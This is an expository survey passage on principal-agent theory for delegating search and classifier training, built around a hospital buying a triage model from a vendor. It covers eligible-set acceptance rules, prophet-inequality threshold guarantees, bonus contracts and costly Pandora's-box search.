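# Delegating Machine Learning and Search to a Self-Interested Agent: Acceptance Rules, Contracts and Their Limits

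## Two ways to steer an agent: accepting proposals and paying for results

Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegated work. A principal wants something done and sets the terms in advance, and an agent does the work while pursuing his own payoff within those terms. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) gave an early formulation and defined agency broadly, as arising whenever one party acts for another in some domain of decisions, including employment and government. More recently, computer scientists have applied the theory to two commonly delegated tasks, searching a large space of possible solutions and training a machine-learning model. They ask how much the principal loses by delegating and which rules keep that loss small.

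A hospital wants a triage classifier, a program that reads the record of each patient arriving in the emergency department and marks the urgent ones. Nobody on staff can train one, so the hospital buys it from a software vendor. The hospital is the principal and the vendor is the agent. Both want the classifier to work, but careful training costs the vendor money, since it requires gathering more records and having doctors spend more hours correcting labels, and the hospital sees only the finished product.

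### What the principal cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two kinds of ignorance. One is hidden action, also called moral hazard, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does and the outcome depends partly on chance. If effort alone determined the outcome, the principal could infer from a bad classifier that the vendor was lazy. Because chance also plays a part, a bad classifier may instead come from careful work on difficult data. Arrow's own example is the physician, whose diligence the patient cannot check.

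With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. The principal may see exactly what the agent chose and still not know whether it was the best choice available to him. For example, the vendor may have trained six models and shown the hospital only one. Holmström (2016) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that he met this problem in his first job, when a Finnish conglomerate sent him to its factories to collect data for a central planning model. The people who held the data wanted to know which numbers would secure the resources for their own plans.

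In the basic models of both kinds, the principal moves first by announcing a rule that she cannot later change, which economists call commitment. The agent then chooses his best response, the action that gives him the highest expected payoff under that rule. She can predict his choice without observing it because the models assume she knows his costs, his preferences and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. This is a strong assumption for a principal such as a hospital's purchasing office.

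The loss is the shortfall from the first-best benchmark, which is what the principal would get if she did the work herself or could dictate the agent's actions. A rule's approximation ratio is the fraction of that benchmark that the rule guarantees in every case considered. A ratio of one half means the principal can expect at least half of the benchmark even in the worst of these cases.

### Restricting what the principal will accept

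Suppose first that the hospital cannot vary the price with the quality of what it gets, but can still reject what it is offered. The study of this device goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 article. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) summarise his model in the working paper *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. In this model, someone must choose a number from an interval. The best number depends on circumstances that only the agent observes, and the agent's favourite number differs from the principal's. The principal lets the agent choose, but only within limits she fixes beforehand.

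To see how such limits work, suppose the vendor chooses the share of patients that the classifier marks as urgent. The hospital knows only that the right share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent. The vendor learns the exact figure from the data but prefers one 4 points higher, because missed emergencies hurt its reputation more than crowded waiting rooms do. Without a limit, it always overshoots by 4 points. If the hospital imposes a ceiling of 26 per cent, the vendor still overshoots by 4 points when the right share is below 22. When the right share is between 22 and 30, the vendor chooses 26, which is the average of the right shares in that range. If the hospital's loss is the square of the error in percentage points, the ceiling cuts its average loss from 16 to about 11.7, and no other ceiling does better.

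With a vendor whose bias is only 2 points, the best ceiling rises to 28. This illustrates Holmström's main result, which later writers called the ally principle, that the principal should give the agent more discretion the closer his preferences are to hers. But Holmström mostly considered permitted sets that form a single interval. Armstrong and Vickers cite later work in which the best permitted set has gaps and a better-aligned agent may get less discretion.

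Buying software is usually more like picking from a few candidates than choosing a point on a scale. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies that situation. The agent has a set of projects available, but the principal does not know which ones. She can verify the characteristics of the project he selects, but she never learns what else he could have offered. She steers his choice by committing to accept only certain projects, called the eligible set.

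The hospital can do better by rejecting some models that would leave it better off than nothing, as a second invented case shows. The vendor can always adapt a model built for another client, which is worth 4 to the hospital and earns the vendor 5. With probability *q* the vendor also has a model suited to this hospital's patients, worth 7 to the hospital but only 3 to the vendor. If the hospital accepts both, the vendor always proposes the adapted model and the hospital gets 4. If the hospital accepts only models worth at least 6, it gets 7 when the better model exists and nothing when it does not, so 7*q* on average. The strict rule gives the hospital more on average when *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

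Under a strict rule, the hospital sometimes turns down the adapted model when it is the only one available, even though accepting it would be better than going without. The rule works only to the extent that the hospital's commitment to it holds, because a vendor who expects the hospital to give way will offer the adapted model every time.

If the hospital could see everything the vendor had and choose for itself, it would expect 4 + 3*q*, the first best. The approximation ratio is the expected value under the better of the two rules divided by the first best. It is lowest at *q* = 4/7, where either rule yields 4 and the first best is about 5.7. A hospital that knows *q* can therefore secure at least 70 per cent of the first best in this example. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) proved that a well-chosen minimum standard secures at least half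 under far more general conditions.

Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best rule rather than a guaranteed fraction. In their model, each project has a payoff *u* for the agent and a part *v* that matters only to the principal, who may also put some weight on *u*. They show that for each level of *u*, she should accept projects whose *v* reaches some minimum. If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, that minimum excludes some projects that would benefit her. If she accepted every project of positive value to her, she could do better by banning those worth barely more than zero. She would lose little from the ban, and it would sometimes lead the agent to propose a project worth distinctly more to her. The gain is larger where *u* is high, because a ban there leaves the agent more alternatives to fall back on. She should therefore be most demanding about the proposals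 with the highest *u*. If the agent never has more than one project, a ban can't lead him to a better one, so she should accept every project that benefits her.

In this model the agent has all his projects in front of him when he chooses. Often, though, options appear one at a time, and he must immediately take each one or give it up for good. Computer scientists call this kind of search "online".

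### Tying money to the result

Suppose now that the hospital can make the price depend on how the classifier performs. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that maps each measurable result to a payment. Ross pointed out that if the fee could depend on the agent's act, the principal could pay only for the act she wanted, and the problem would lose most of its interest. Contracts pay for results instead because the act is difficult and costly to monitor.

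Suppose the deployed classifier either meets an agreed standard, which is worth 10 to the hospital, or fails to, which is worth nothing. Careful training costs the vendor 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. Careless training costs nothing, and the vendor has no better use for its time. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs.

If the hospital could order careful training and reimburse the cost, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, which is the first best. A flat fee does not achieve this, because the vendor collects it whether or not it trains carefully, and saves 2 by not doing so. The hospital might as well pay nothing and expect 0.3 × 10 = 3.

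A bonus *b*, payable only on success, changes the vendor's sums. Careful training brings in 0.8*b* − 2 and careless training 0.3*b*. The first is at least as large as the second when

0.8*b* − 2 ≥ 0.3*b*, that is, when *b* ≥ 2 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 4.

The smallest bonus that induces effort is the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of success. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) generalizes this rule to teams of agents. At a bonus of exactly 4, the vendor is indifferent. Economists conventionally assume that he then does what the principal prefers, since a slightly larger bonus would make him prefer it too.

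With the bonus at 4, the hospital expects to pay 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and keep 8 − 3.2 = 4.8. That is more than the 3 it would get if the vendor made no effort, but 1.2 less than the first best of 6. The vendor gains that 1.2, since it receives 3.2 on average for work that costs it 2. The two sides together still get 6, so no value is lost.

The hospital cannot recover the surplus by lowering the bonus, because the vendor stops working carefully if the bonus falls below 4. The obstacle is limited liability, the requirement that payments to the agent cannot be negative. With a bonus of 4, a careless vendor still succeeds three times in ten, so it collects 1.2 on average and pays no penalty when it fails. Careful work must therefore be worth at least 1.2 to the vendor.

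Without limited liability, the vendor's surplus would vanish. Holmström's remedy for a risk-neutral agent is to rent him the whole enterprise. The vendor pays the hospital 6 up front and keeps the full 10 if the classifier succeeds. Careful training then earns the vendor 8 − 6 − 2 = 0 on average and careless training 3 − 6 = −3, so the vendor works carefully and the hospital gets 6 whatever happens. But one time in five the careful vendor loses 8, including the cost of the work. A small company may not have the money. A risk-averse one would want compensation for the gamble, and the principal would bear that cost too.

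Limited liability can prevent worthwhile effort as well as shift money from one side to the other. If the 10 is replaced by a general value *V*, effort raises the expected value of the classifier by 0.5*V* and costs 2, so it is worthwhile whenever *V* exceeds 4. But the hospital must pay 3.2 to get that effort, and will do so only when *V* exceeds 6.4. When *V* is between 4 and 6.4, the hospital rationally settles for careless work, even though effort could have made both sides better off.

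With only two possible results, a bonus of 4 is the same as a 40 per cent share of the value created. The two forms of contract differ once performance can take many values, as when a client pays for a trained classifier according to its test accuracy.

### Which device fits where

Restricting the eligible set suits a principal who can judge a proposal when it arrives but cannot pay more for a better one. The standard example is a regulator. Kleinberg and Kleinberg describe companies that study possible merger structures and propose one to the authority, which can approve or refuse it but cannot pay for a structure that serves the public better. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, add the example of investors who rely on a financial adviser whose pay does not depend on the investors' returns. Armstrong and Vickers argue that an authority that cares about the total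 gain to firms and consumers may do better by blocking every merger that hurts consumers. This rule blocks some mergers with a positive total gain, but it also stops firms with several possible mergers from choosing the most profitable one if it hurts consumers.

Payment by results suits clients and contractors when money already changes hands and the client can measure afterwards what she got. Dütting and colleagues mention a brand that pays a social-media influencer according to the sales a post brings in, and a brand that might pay for an AI agent's marketing content by profit or audience engagement instead of by the amount of text. Even when money is available, there can be good reason not to offer a bonus, because an agent who earns one on a single task may neglect other tasks that nobody measures. The hospital can both refuse any classifier that misses too many emergencies in a trial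 and pay a bonus based on how the accepted one performs in use.

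## Accepting only proposals above a threshold

In the second example, the hospital knew which two models the vendor might have. Kleinberg and Kleinberg asked how much a principal can secure by setting a minimum standard when nobody can predict what the agent's search will find. Their guarantee of one half holds however much the agent's interests differ from the principal's, and they proved it by reducing the question to an older problem about gamblers.

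### The model

The agent examines *n* candidate solutions, each drawn independently at random from the same distribution. Each solution has a nonnegative value *x* to the principal and a nonnegative value *y* to the agent. In the hospital's case, the vendor trains *n* classifiers, *x* is what a classifier is worth on the hospital's patients, and *y* is the vendor's profit from supplying it. The model allows any relation between *x* and *y*, so the classifiers that earn the vendor most may be the best or the worst ones for the hospital.

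The principal knows *n* and the distribution but sees none of the draws. The agent shows her one solution. As before, she can only accept or reject it, and if she rejects it, both sides get zero.

The first best here is the expected value of the largest *x* among the same *n* draws, so it assumes the principal would search exactly as hard as the agent. Kleinberg and Kleinberg treat *n* as the agent's level of effort and hold it fixed. In a separate model, they analyse search that is costly for the agent.

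### Why one proposal is enough

A principal might try to do better with a more elaborate procedure than accepting or rejecting a proposal. For instance, she could ask for a report on all *n* candidates and use a formula to choose from it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg describe every such procedure as a set of messages the agent may send and a rule, fixed in advance, that turns each message into one solution or none. If the rule picks a solution the agent never found, nobody can adopt it and the agent suffers a penalty.

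Their first lemma is that the principal can replace any such procedure with an eligible set and a single proposal, and lose nothing. She lists every solution that the procedure can lead to when the agent responds optimally, announces that list as her eligible set, and asks for one proposal. If the agent proposes whatever the old procedure would have selected, both sides get what they got before.

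He has no reason to propose anything else. If he proposes a solution off the list, she rejects it and he gets zero, which is no better than what he was already getting. If he proposes a different solution on the list, some message in the old procedure would have produced it. His best response was not to send that message, so he cannot prefer that solution now.

*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) states that every deterministic mechanism is equivalent to a menu from which the agent picks. Economists call this the taxation principle.

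The word "deterministic" matters because allowing lotteries in the menu, as *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) does, sometimes helps the principal a great deal. Suppose a safe option is always available and worth 1 to both the principal and the agent. A risky option is worth 10 to the principal with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the agent gets 0.9 from it when it succeeds. If the principal chose for herself, she would expect 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.9. With an ordinary eligible set she expects only 1, because the agent always proposes the safe option if she allows it, and if she forbids it she has only a 0.1 chance of getting 10. If she instead commits to accepting the safe option 80 per cent of the time, the agent expects only 0.8 from proposing it. He then proposes the risky option whenever it has succeeded, and she expects 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72.

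The trick works only if the agent gets something from the risky option. Bechtel and Dughmi show that if he gets nothing from it, no lottery brings the principal more than 1. Randomizing therefore doesn't improve the fraction she is guaranteed in the worst case, so eligible sets are enough for studying that fraction.

### High payoff as early arrival

Once the principal has announced an eligible set, the agent discards any of his *n* draws that are ineligible and proposes the remaining draw with the highest *y*.

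We can instead treat the draws as arriving in order, from highest *y* to lowest. Kleinberg and Kleinberg give each draw an arrival time of *e*^(−*y*), but any decreasing function of *y* would work. The eligible draw with the highest *y* is then the first eligible one to arrive, so the principal gets the same solution as an observer who watches the draws arrive, takes the first eligible one and stops.

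For example, suppose the agent has three solutions with (*x*, *y*) equal to (8, 2), (3, 9) and (6, 5), and the principal accepts any solution with *x* of at least 5. The agent proposes the one worth 6 to her because it earns him 5, while the other eligible solution earns him 2. If the solutions instead arrive one at a time in decreasing order of *y*, their *x* values are 3, 6 and 8, and the first to reach 5 is again the 6. In the actual model, the agent sees all his draws at once and the principal sees only one. But the two descriptions always give the same *x*, so a theorem about one also applies to the other.

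Probabilists have studied the observer's problem since the 1970s. In their version, a gambler knows the distributions of *n* independent values and sees the values one at a time. He can take only one, and he must decide whether to take each value before seeing the next. A prophet who could foresee all the values would take the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees that the gambler can expect at least a fixed fraction of what the prophet expects.

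*Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality* (Zhang, 2026) traces the first such guarantee, one half, to Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston in 1977 and 1978. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn proved that the gambler can achieve it by fixing a single threshold before he starts and taking the first value above it. No rule can guarantee him more than half in general. For example, if the safe option above arrives before the risky one, the gambler expects 1 whether he takes it or waits, while the prophet expects 1.9. As the jackpot becomes rarer and proportionally larger, the prophet's expected value approaches 2.

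Not all of these results carry over to delegation, because the classical gambler sees values in an order that doesn't depend on them, while in delegation the order comes from *y*, which may depend on *x*. An agent whose interests directly oppose the principal's will in effect present her worst eligible option first. A prophet inequality is therefore useful here only if its rule still works when someone who has already seen every value picks the order. Bechtel and Dughmi point out that Samuel-Cahn's threshold still works in this case, and the reason is clear from its proof.

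### The median threshold

Let *M* be the largest *x* among the *n* draws. The principal sets a threshold *t* at the median of *M*, so that *M* exceeds *t* with probability one half, and accepts any proposal with *x* above *t*.

The excess of a draw is the amount by which its *x* exceeds *t*, or zero if it doesn't. Let *S* be the sum of the expected excesses of all *n* draws.

The benchmark can't be very large compared with *t* and *S*. The largest value is at most *t* plus the largest excess, and the largest excess is at most the sum of them all. On average, then,

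E[*M*] ≤ *t* + *S*.

With probability one half, at least one draw clears the threshold *t*. The agent then proposes one that does, since he gains from having a proposal accepted, and the principal receives at least *t*. The threshold itself therefore contributes *t*/2 to her expected payoff.

She also receives the excess of whatever he proposes. Count that excess only in the cases where he has no choice, because exactly one draw clears the threshold. Fix one draw. All *n* draws fall short with probability one half, so the other *n* − 1 fall short with probability at least one half. Since the draws are independent, whether the others fall short says nothing about the value of this one. On average it therefore contributes at least half of its own expected excess. Adding up over all the draws gives *S*/2, and altogether

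E[principal's payoff] ≥ *t*/2 + *S*/2 ≥ E[*M*]/2.

The argument's only assumption about the agent's preferences is that he proposes something eligible when he can. When several draws clear the threshold, the calculation counts the principal's payoff as no more than *t*, the least he could give her. So she doesn't need to know *y* or how it relates to *x*. The draws don't even have to come from the same distribution. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, makes the corresponding point about the gambler, whose threshold stays the same if someone reorders the distributions.

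If some values of *x* have positive probability, there may be no *t* that *M* exceeds with probability exactly one half. Kleinberg and Kleinberg then set *t* to the median of *M* and consider two rules, one that accepts *x* above *t* and one that also accepts *x* equal to *t*. Choosing between these rules at random, with suitable probabilities, lets something through with probability one half. The argument therefore applies to the random choice, and the better of the two rules does at least as well.

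The median isn't the only threshold that works. If *p* is the probability that at least one draw clears *t*, the same counting gives the principal at least

*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *S*,

an average of *t* and *S*. Any threshold for which both *t* and *S* are at least half of E[*M*] is therefore good enough. Zhang lists two besides the median. One is half of E[*M*] itself, and *S* is then large enough because *t* + *S* is at least E[*M*]. The other is the balanced threshold, the value at which *t* equals *S*. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation*, build on the balanced threshold. They prove that the principal keeps her half under any dependence of *y* on *x*, even if an indifferent agent always resolves ties against her. Their theorem also covers some problems in which the agent proposes several options at once.

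### Three guarantees

Kleinberg and Kleinberg derive three results from the link with stopping rules, each under stronger conditions than the one before.

The guarantee of one half holds for every distribution and every relation between *x* and *y*, and the principal needs to observe only the *x* of the proposal. No better general guarantee is possible. Suppose the vendor trains ten classifiers. Each is worth 100 to the hospital with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise worth 1, and the vendor earns more from any ordinary classifier than from any exceptional one. If the hospital could pick for itself, it would expect about 1.99. If it accepts everything, the vendor almost always has an ordinary classifier to propose, so the hospital expects about 1. If it accepts only exceptional classifiers, it has about a 1 per cent chance of getting 100, so it again expects about 1. If it accepts the exceptional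 ones and a tenth of the ordinary ones, chosen by an irrelevant feature, it expects about 1.04. This gain disappears as the number of draws grows.

The second guarantee is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent. It requires *x* and *y* to be independent, so the agent's profit from a solution carries no information about its worth to the principal. It also requires both distributions to be atomless, meaning no single value has positive probability. The principal still needs to see only *x*. She sets *t* so that all *n* draws fall short of it with probability 1/*e*.

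The proof shows what independence does. If *y* carries no information about *x*, the agent's favourite among the eligible draws is, from the principal's point of view, an eligible draw picked at random. For any level *v* above *t*, her chance of ending up with more than *v* is therefore

(1 − 1/*e*) × Pr(*x* > *v*) / Pr(*x* > *t*).

A single draw clears *t* with probability 1 − *e*^(−1/*n*), which is less than 1/*n*. So for any level *v* above *t*, her chance of exceeding *v* is at least (1 − 1/*e*) × *n* × Pr(*x* > *v*). The factor *n* × Pr(*x* > *v*) is at least the chance that the best of *n* draws exceeds *v*. For levels below *t*, she succeeds whenever any draw is eligible, which has probability 1 − 1/*e*. Her chance of exceeding any given level is therefore at least 1 − 1/*e* times what it would be if she chose for herself, and the same holds for the averages.

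Summaries of the result sometimes omit the condition on *x* and *y*. For example, the reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin states the 1 − 1/*e* guarantee for independent and identically distributed draws. The ten classifiers above meet that description, but the hospital can get barely more than one half with them because the vendor's profit is low precisely where the value to the hospital is high. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume identically distributed draws in all three guarantees, and the second also requires *x* and *y* to be independent within each draw.

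The atomless condition matters too. *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities* (2024) discusses an example of Samuel-Cahn's in which each draw is worth 0, some amount between 0 and 1, or 1. With a fixed threshold, the gambler must be willing to accept either every intermediate prize or none. For the worst choice of prizes and probabilities, his guarantee falls back to one half as *n* grows, even though the draws are identically distributed.

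The third guarantee requires that the principal also observe the proposal's *y*, and that *x* and *y* still be independent and atomless. She can then vary the threshold with *y*, requiring a higher *x* when the agent stands to gain more. A high *y* corresponds to an early arrival in the gambler's problem, when the gambler should be choosy because many values are still to come. The guaranteed fraction is (1 − 6/*n*) × 0.745. Armstrong and Vickers derived a rule of the same form in economics.

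That formula is weak for small *n*. It guarantees nothing up to *n* = 6 and exceeds 1 − 1/*e* only from *n* = 40. The factor 1 − 6/*n* comes from approximations in the proof, and a principal who sees *y* can always ignore *y* and rely on the second guarantee. The constant 0.745 cannot be improved, because Theodore Hill and Robert Kertz showed in the 1980s that no stopping rule does better on identically distributed draws, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg convert any better delegation rule into a stopping rule that would exceed that bound.

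### A case with uniform values

All these fractions describe worst cases. For a milder case, suppose *x* and *y* are independent, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the principal accepts proposals with *x* above *t*.

Something clears the threshold with probability 1 − *t*ⁿ. The agent's proposal is then a random eligible draw, equally likely to lie anywhere between *t* and 1, so its average is (1 + *t*)/2. Her expected payoff is

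(1 − *t*ⁿ)(1 + *t*)/2.

Raising *t* improves the average proposal but makes it more likely that she gets nothing. For *n* = 2 the best threshold is *t* = 1/3, which gives her 16/27, or about 0.593. She would get 1/2 if she accepted anything and 2/3 if she searched for herself, so the threshold gives her eight ninths of the first best. For *n* = 10 the best threshold is about 0.725, which gives her about 0.83 against a first best of 10/11, or about 0.91. Without a threshold she would still get only 1/2, because the proposal's value to her is a random draw, so only the agent would benefit from the extra search.

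The thresholds from the proofs do quite differently on the same problem:

| Rule | Threshold, *n* = 2 | Payoff, *n* = 2 | Threshold, *n* = 10 | Payoff, *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal searches for herself | none | 0.667 | none | 0.909 |
| Best threshold that varies with *y* | 0 to 0.45 | 0.600 | 0 to 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Best fixed threshold | 0.333 | 0.593 | 0.725 | 0.828 |
| Balanced threshold (*t* = *S*) | 0.382 | 0.590 | 0.642 | 0.811 |
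| Half of E[*M*] | 0.333 | 0.593 | 0.455 | 0.727 |
| All draws fall short with probability 1/*e* | 0.607 | 0.508 | 0.905 | 0.602 |
| Median of *M* | 0.707 | 0.427 | 0.933 | 0.483 |
| Accept anything | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The median threshold, the one behind the guarantee of one half, leaves the principal worse off here than having no standard at all. It is set so that half of the time no draw passes. This is worthwhile when most of the value sits in rare, very good draws, as with the exceptional classifiers, because a strict standard stops the agent from proposing worse ones instead. Here *x* can't exceed 1, so holding out for more than 0.93 gains little. Even with 100 draws, the median threshold gives only about 50 per cent of the first best, while the best fixed threshold gives about 98 per cent.

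This is consistent with the theorem, since 0.483 is more than half of 0.909. But the thresholds in the proof are better read as evidence that a good threshold exists than as a guide to choosing one. A principal who knows the distribution well enough to find the median of *M* can also compute the best threshold for her case, which will never do worse than the one in the proof.

In this example, the principal gains little from seeing *y*. With two draws, the best threshold that varies with *y* requires an *x* of about 0.45 when the agent gains the most and zero when he gains nothing, and it raises her payoff by less than 0.01. With ten draws, it raises her payoff by about 0.02.

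### What the guarantees depend on

The principal has to keep to her rule, as the hospital did. With ten uniform draws and a threshold of 0.725, the agent has only a 4 per cent chance of finding nothing eligible. But if he expects her to accept a proposal below the threshold, her average payoff falls back to 0.5.

The principal also has to know *n*. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the agent searched may matter more to her than knowing what he gains from the proposal, and the uniform case supports this. If the hospital sets its threshold for ten classifiers but the vendor has trained only two, its payoff is about 0.41, which is less than it would get by accepting any proposal. If it sets the threshold for two and the vendor trains ten, it gets 0.67 instead of 0.83. Those mistakes reduce the payoff far more than not seeing *y* does. Yet a vendor can easily misstate *n*.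 Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) say in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* that work on delegated choice standardly takes the number of options as given. Armstrong and Vickers allowed it to be random, but with a distribution that the principal knows.

Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule chosen without knowing the distribution of *x* guarantees any fixed fraction of the first best. For example, a threshold of 5 rejects everything if every solution is worth less than 5 and accepts everything if every solution is worth more. Past data can replace full knowledge of the distribution, though. Zhang gives a proof that a gambler still gets his half on average if he sets his threshold at the largest of *n* earlier values, one from each distribution. The proof assumes that the order of arrival is unrelated to the values, so it applies directly to delegation when *y*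 is independent of *x*.

The draws must be independent, which is a stronger assumption for trained models than it may seem. If a vendor trains ten classifiers on the same patient records, they will tend to be all good or all poor, depending on the records. The median argument fails in this case because the tenth classifier is more likely to fail if the other nine do. Bechtel and Dughmi left open whether comparable guarantees hold without independence.

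Finally, the principal must be able to verify the *x* of each proposal, since otherwise the agent could claim any number he liked for his favourite. She doesn't need to verify the solutions he kept back. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption by pointing to proposals that come with easily checked evidence, such as a job applicant's CV or a detailed analysis of a merger. The hospital can check *x* by running the classifier on patient records that it never gave to the vendor.

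## Search that costs effort, and choosing several options

The guarantees so far assume that the agent examines a fixed number of candidates at no cost. A real vendor pays for every attempt and stops when another one no longer seems worth the money. The acceptance rule therefore affects both what he examines and what he proposes. If the rule is too strict, he may not search at all.

### Weitzman's boxes

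The economist Martin Weitzman published the standard model of costly search in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each holding a prize of value *v*. She knows the distribution of each prize's value, and the values are independent. Opening a box costs *c*, which may differ from box to box. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes and keeps at most one of the prizes she has found. Computer scientists call this the Pandora's box problem.

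Her next move could depend on everything she has found so far, so the number of possible plans is huge. Weitzman showed that she needs only one number per box, its reservation value. Suppose she already holds a prize worth *z*. Opening another box improves on it by (*v* − *z*)⁺, which is the excess of the new prize over *z*, or zero if there is none. The reservation value is the *z* at which the average improvement just pays for opening the box:

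E[(*v* − *z*)⁺] = *c*.

A box is worth opening only if the best prize she holds is less than the box's reservation value. Her best plan is to open boxes in decreasing order of reservation value and stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. She never opens a box whose reservation value is negative.

A risky box can have a higher reservation value than a safe one with the same average prize. If opening a box costs 1, a box that certainly contains 5 has a reservation value of 4, while a box that contains 20 with probability 1/4 and is otherwise empty has a reservation value of 16. She should open the risky box first, because she can still open the safe one if the risky one is empty.

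### Options that either work or fail

Kleinberg and Kleinberg studied delegation with costly search in a special case of this problem that they call the binary model. Both sides know the full list of options but not which ones work. Each option works with probability *p*, independently of the others, and is then worth *x* to the principal and *y* to the agent. If it doesn't work, it is worth nothing to either. The agent must pay *c* to test whether an option works. Both sides know all these numbers in advance, but the principal doesn't see which tests the agent runs.

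The principal's payoff also falls by the cost of the tests. Kleinberg and Kleinberg regard the agent's spending as waste that the principal would like to avoid. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* instead studies the cost the principal pays to check what the agent tells her.

With only two outcomes, the equation for the reservation value becomes *p*(*x* − *z*) = *c*, so an option's index is *x* − *c*/*p* for the principal and *y* − *c*/*p* for the agent. The agent tests the eligible options in decreasing order of his index and proposes the first one that works, since it is worth more to him than the index of any untested option.

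Suppose the vendor has two ways of building the triage classifier, and a pilot study costing 1 would show whether each of them works:

| Option | Chance of working | Cost of test | Worth to hospital | Worth to vendor | Hospital's index | Vendor's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

If the hospital accepts either option, the vendor tests B first and turns to A only if B fails. The hospital gets B half of the time and A a quarter of the time, and the tests cost 1.5 on average, so it nets 1.5 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 2.5. If the hospital accepts only A, it nets 5 − 1 = 4. If it searched for itself, it would test A first and B only if A failed, and would net 5 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 4.25.

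Accepting only A therefore gives the hospital 94 per cent of the first best. The hospital loses the remaining 0.25 because an eligible set doesn't control the order of testing, and the vendor tests B first whenever it is eligible.

The rule also depends on testing A being worth its cost to the vendor. If A earned him only 1.5, a test would bring in 0.75 on average and cost 1, so he wouldn't run it. If the hospital accepted only A, it would then get nothing. Kleinberg and Kleinberg rule this out by assuming that *c* is at most *p* × *y* for every option.

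### Why half of the value survives

The proof converts costly search into free search by replacing the charge of *c* for every test with a charge of *c*/*p* only when the option works. The average charge is the same, but tests are now free, and the principal's value for an option that works is *x* − *c*/*p*, which is her index.

This accounting is exact for a searcher who takes the first option that works. A searcher who finds a working option and then takes a different one does worse than the accounting suggests, because she spent effort on a test that brought her nothing. So no search can net more than the expected maximum of these adjusted values, and Weitzman's order achieves it. In the example, A is worth 8 and B is worth 1 after the adjustment, and testing A first gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25, as before. The vendor's order gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.5.

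If the principal accepts only options whose index is above a threshold, the agent tests these in his own order and proposes the first that works, just as the gambler takes the first value above his threshold. By the prophet inequality, a suitable threshold guarantees the principal at least half of the expected maximum of the adjusted values, and so at least half of the net value of her own best search. No higher fraction can be guaranteed in general, because the previous section's safe and risky options are a special case in which the options are binary and tests are free.

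The threshold has to apply to the index. An option worth 12 to the hospital has an index of only 2 if it works one time in ten and costs 1 to test, even though its value makes it look better than A. The principal therefore needs to know each option's cost and chance of success as well as its value.

Sometimes the agent has time for only *n* tests from a longer list. The best search may then choose each test based on earlier results, for example by trying a long shot last if it has already found a decent option and a safer one if it hasn't. The principal fixes the eligible set before any results come in, so Kleinberg and Kleinberg first show that some fixed list of *n* options retains at least 1 − 1/*e* of the value of the best adaptive search. If the principal restricts the agent to that list, the agent can test every option on it, and the threshold argument guarantees her half of the list's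 value. She therefore keeps at least (1/2)(1 − 1/*e*), or about 31.6 per cent, of the value of the best adaptive search. This bound multiplies two worst cases, so the typical loss should be smaller.

### When a test reveals more than success or failure

The guarantee of one half depends on the two-outcome assumption. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) showed that without this assumption no fixed fraction can be guaranteed, even when the principal wants only one option.

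One instance of their construction has 100 identical options. Each is worth 100 to the principal with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. Each is also worth an enormous sum to the agent with a correspondingly tiny probability, independently of its value to the principal, so he too expects 1 from it. Testing an option costs each side 0.995. If the principal searched for herself, she would stop as soon as she found an option worth 100, and would net about 0.32 on average.

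An agent will test an option only if the principal promises to accept it whenever he likes it, even if it is worthless to her, because any refusal would make his expected gain smaller than the effort of testing. Once she promises this, he keeps testing in the hope of his own jackpot, even after he has found hers. She nets about 0.005 with one eligible option and roughly nothing with two, and she makes a loss with more. She therefore keeps less than 2 per cent of the first best, and the fraction shrinks in proportion to the number of options.

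In the binary model, the principal could exclude a bad option without weakening the agent's reason to test a good one. Here the same option can turn out good or bad, and the agent has to spend effort testing it before he learns which.

Bechtel and colleagues also tried dividing the costs differently. If the principal pays for all the tests, the agent has no reason to economise, and she is again not guaranteed any fixed fraction of her first best. She can keep half of it if she wants only one option and the tests cost half what they would have cost if she had run them herself. If she can decide in advance how much of each test's cost the agent bears, she secures a constant fraction without any discount, but she must see which tests he ran to know what to reimburse.

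### Paying for what the search finds

Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior (2025) make this objection in *Designing Exploration Contracts* and let the principal pay for results instead. She promises a nonnegative payment *t* for each prize the agent might deliver. The agent bears the whole cost of the search, and she can't refuse what he selects. In the binary case, the payment raises his index for an option to *y* + *t* − *c*/*p*.

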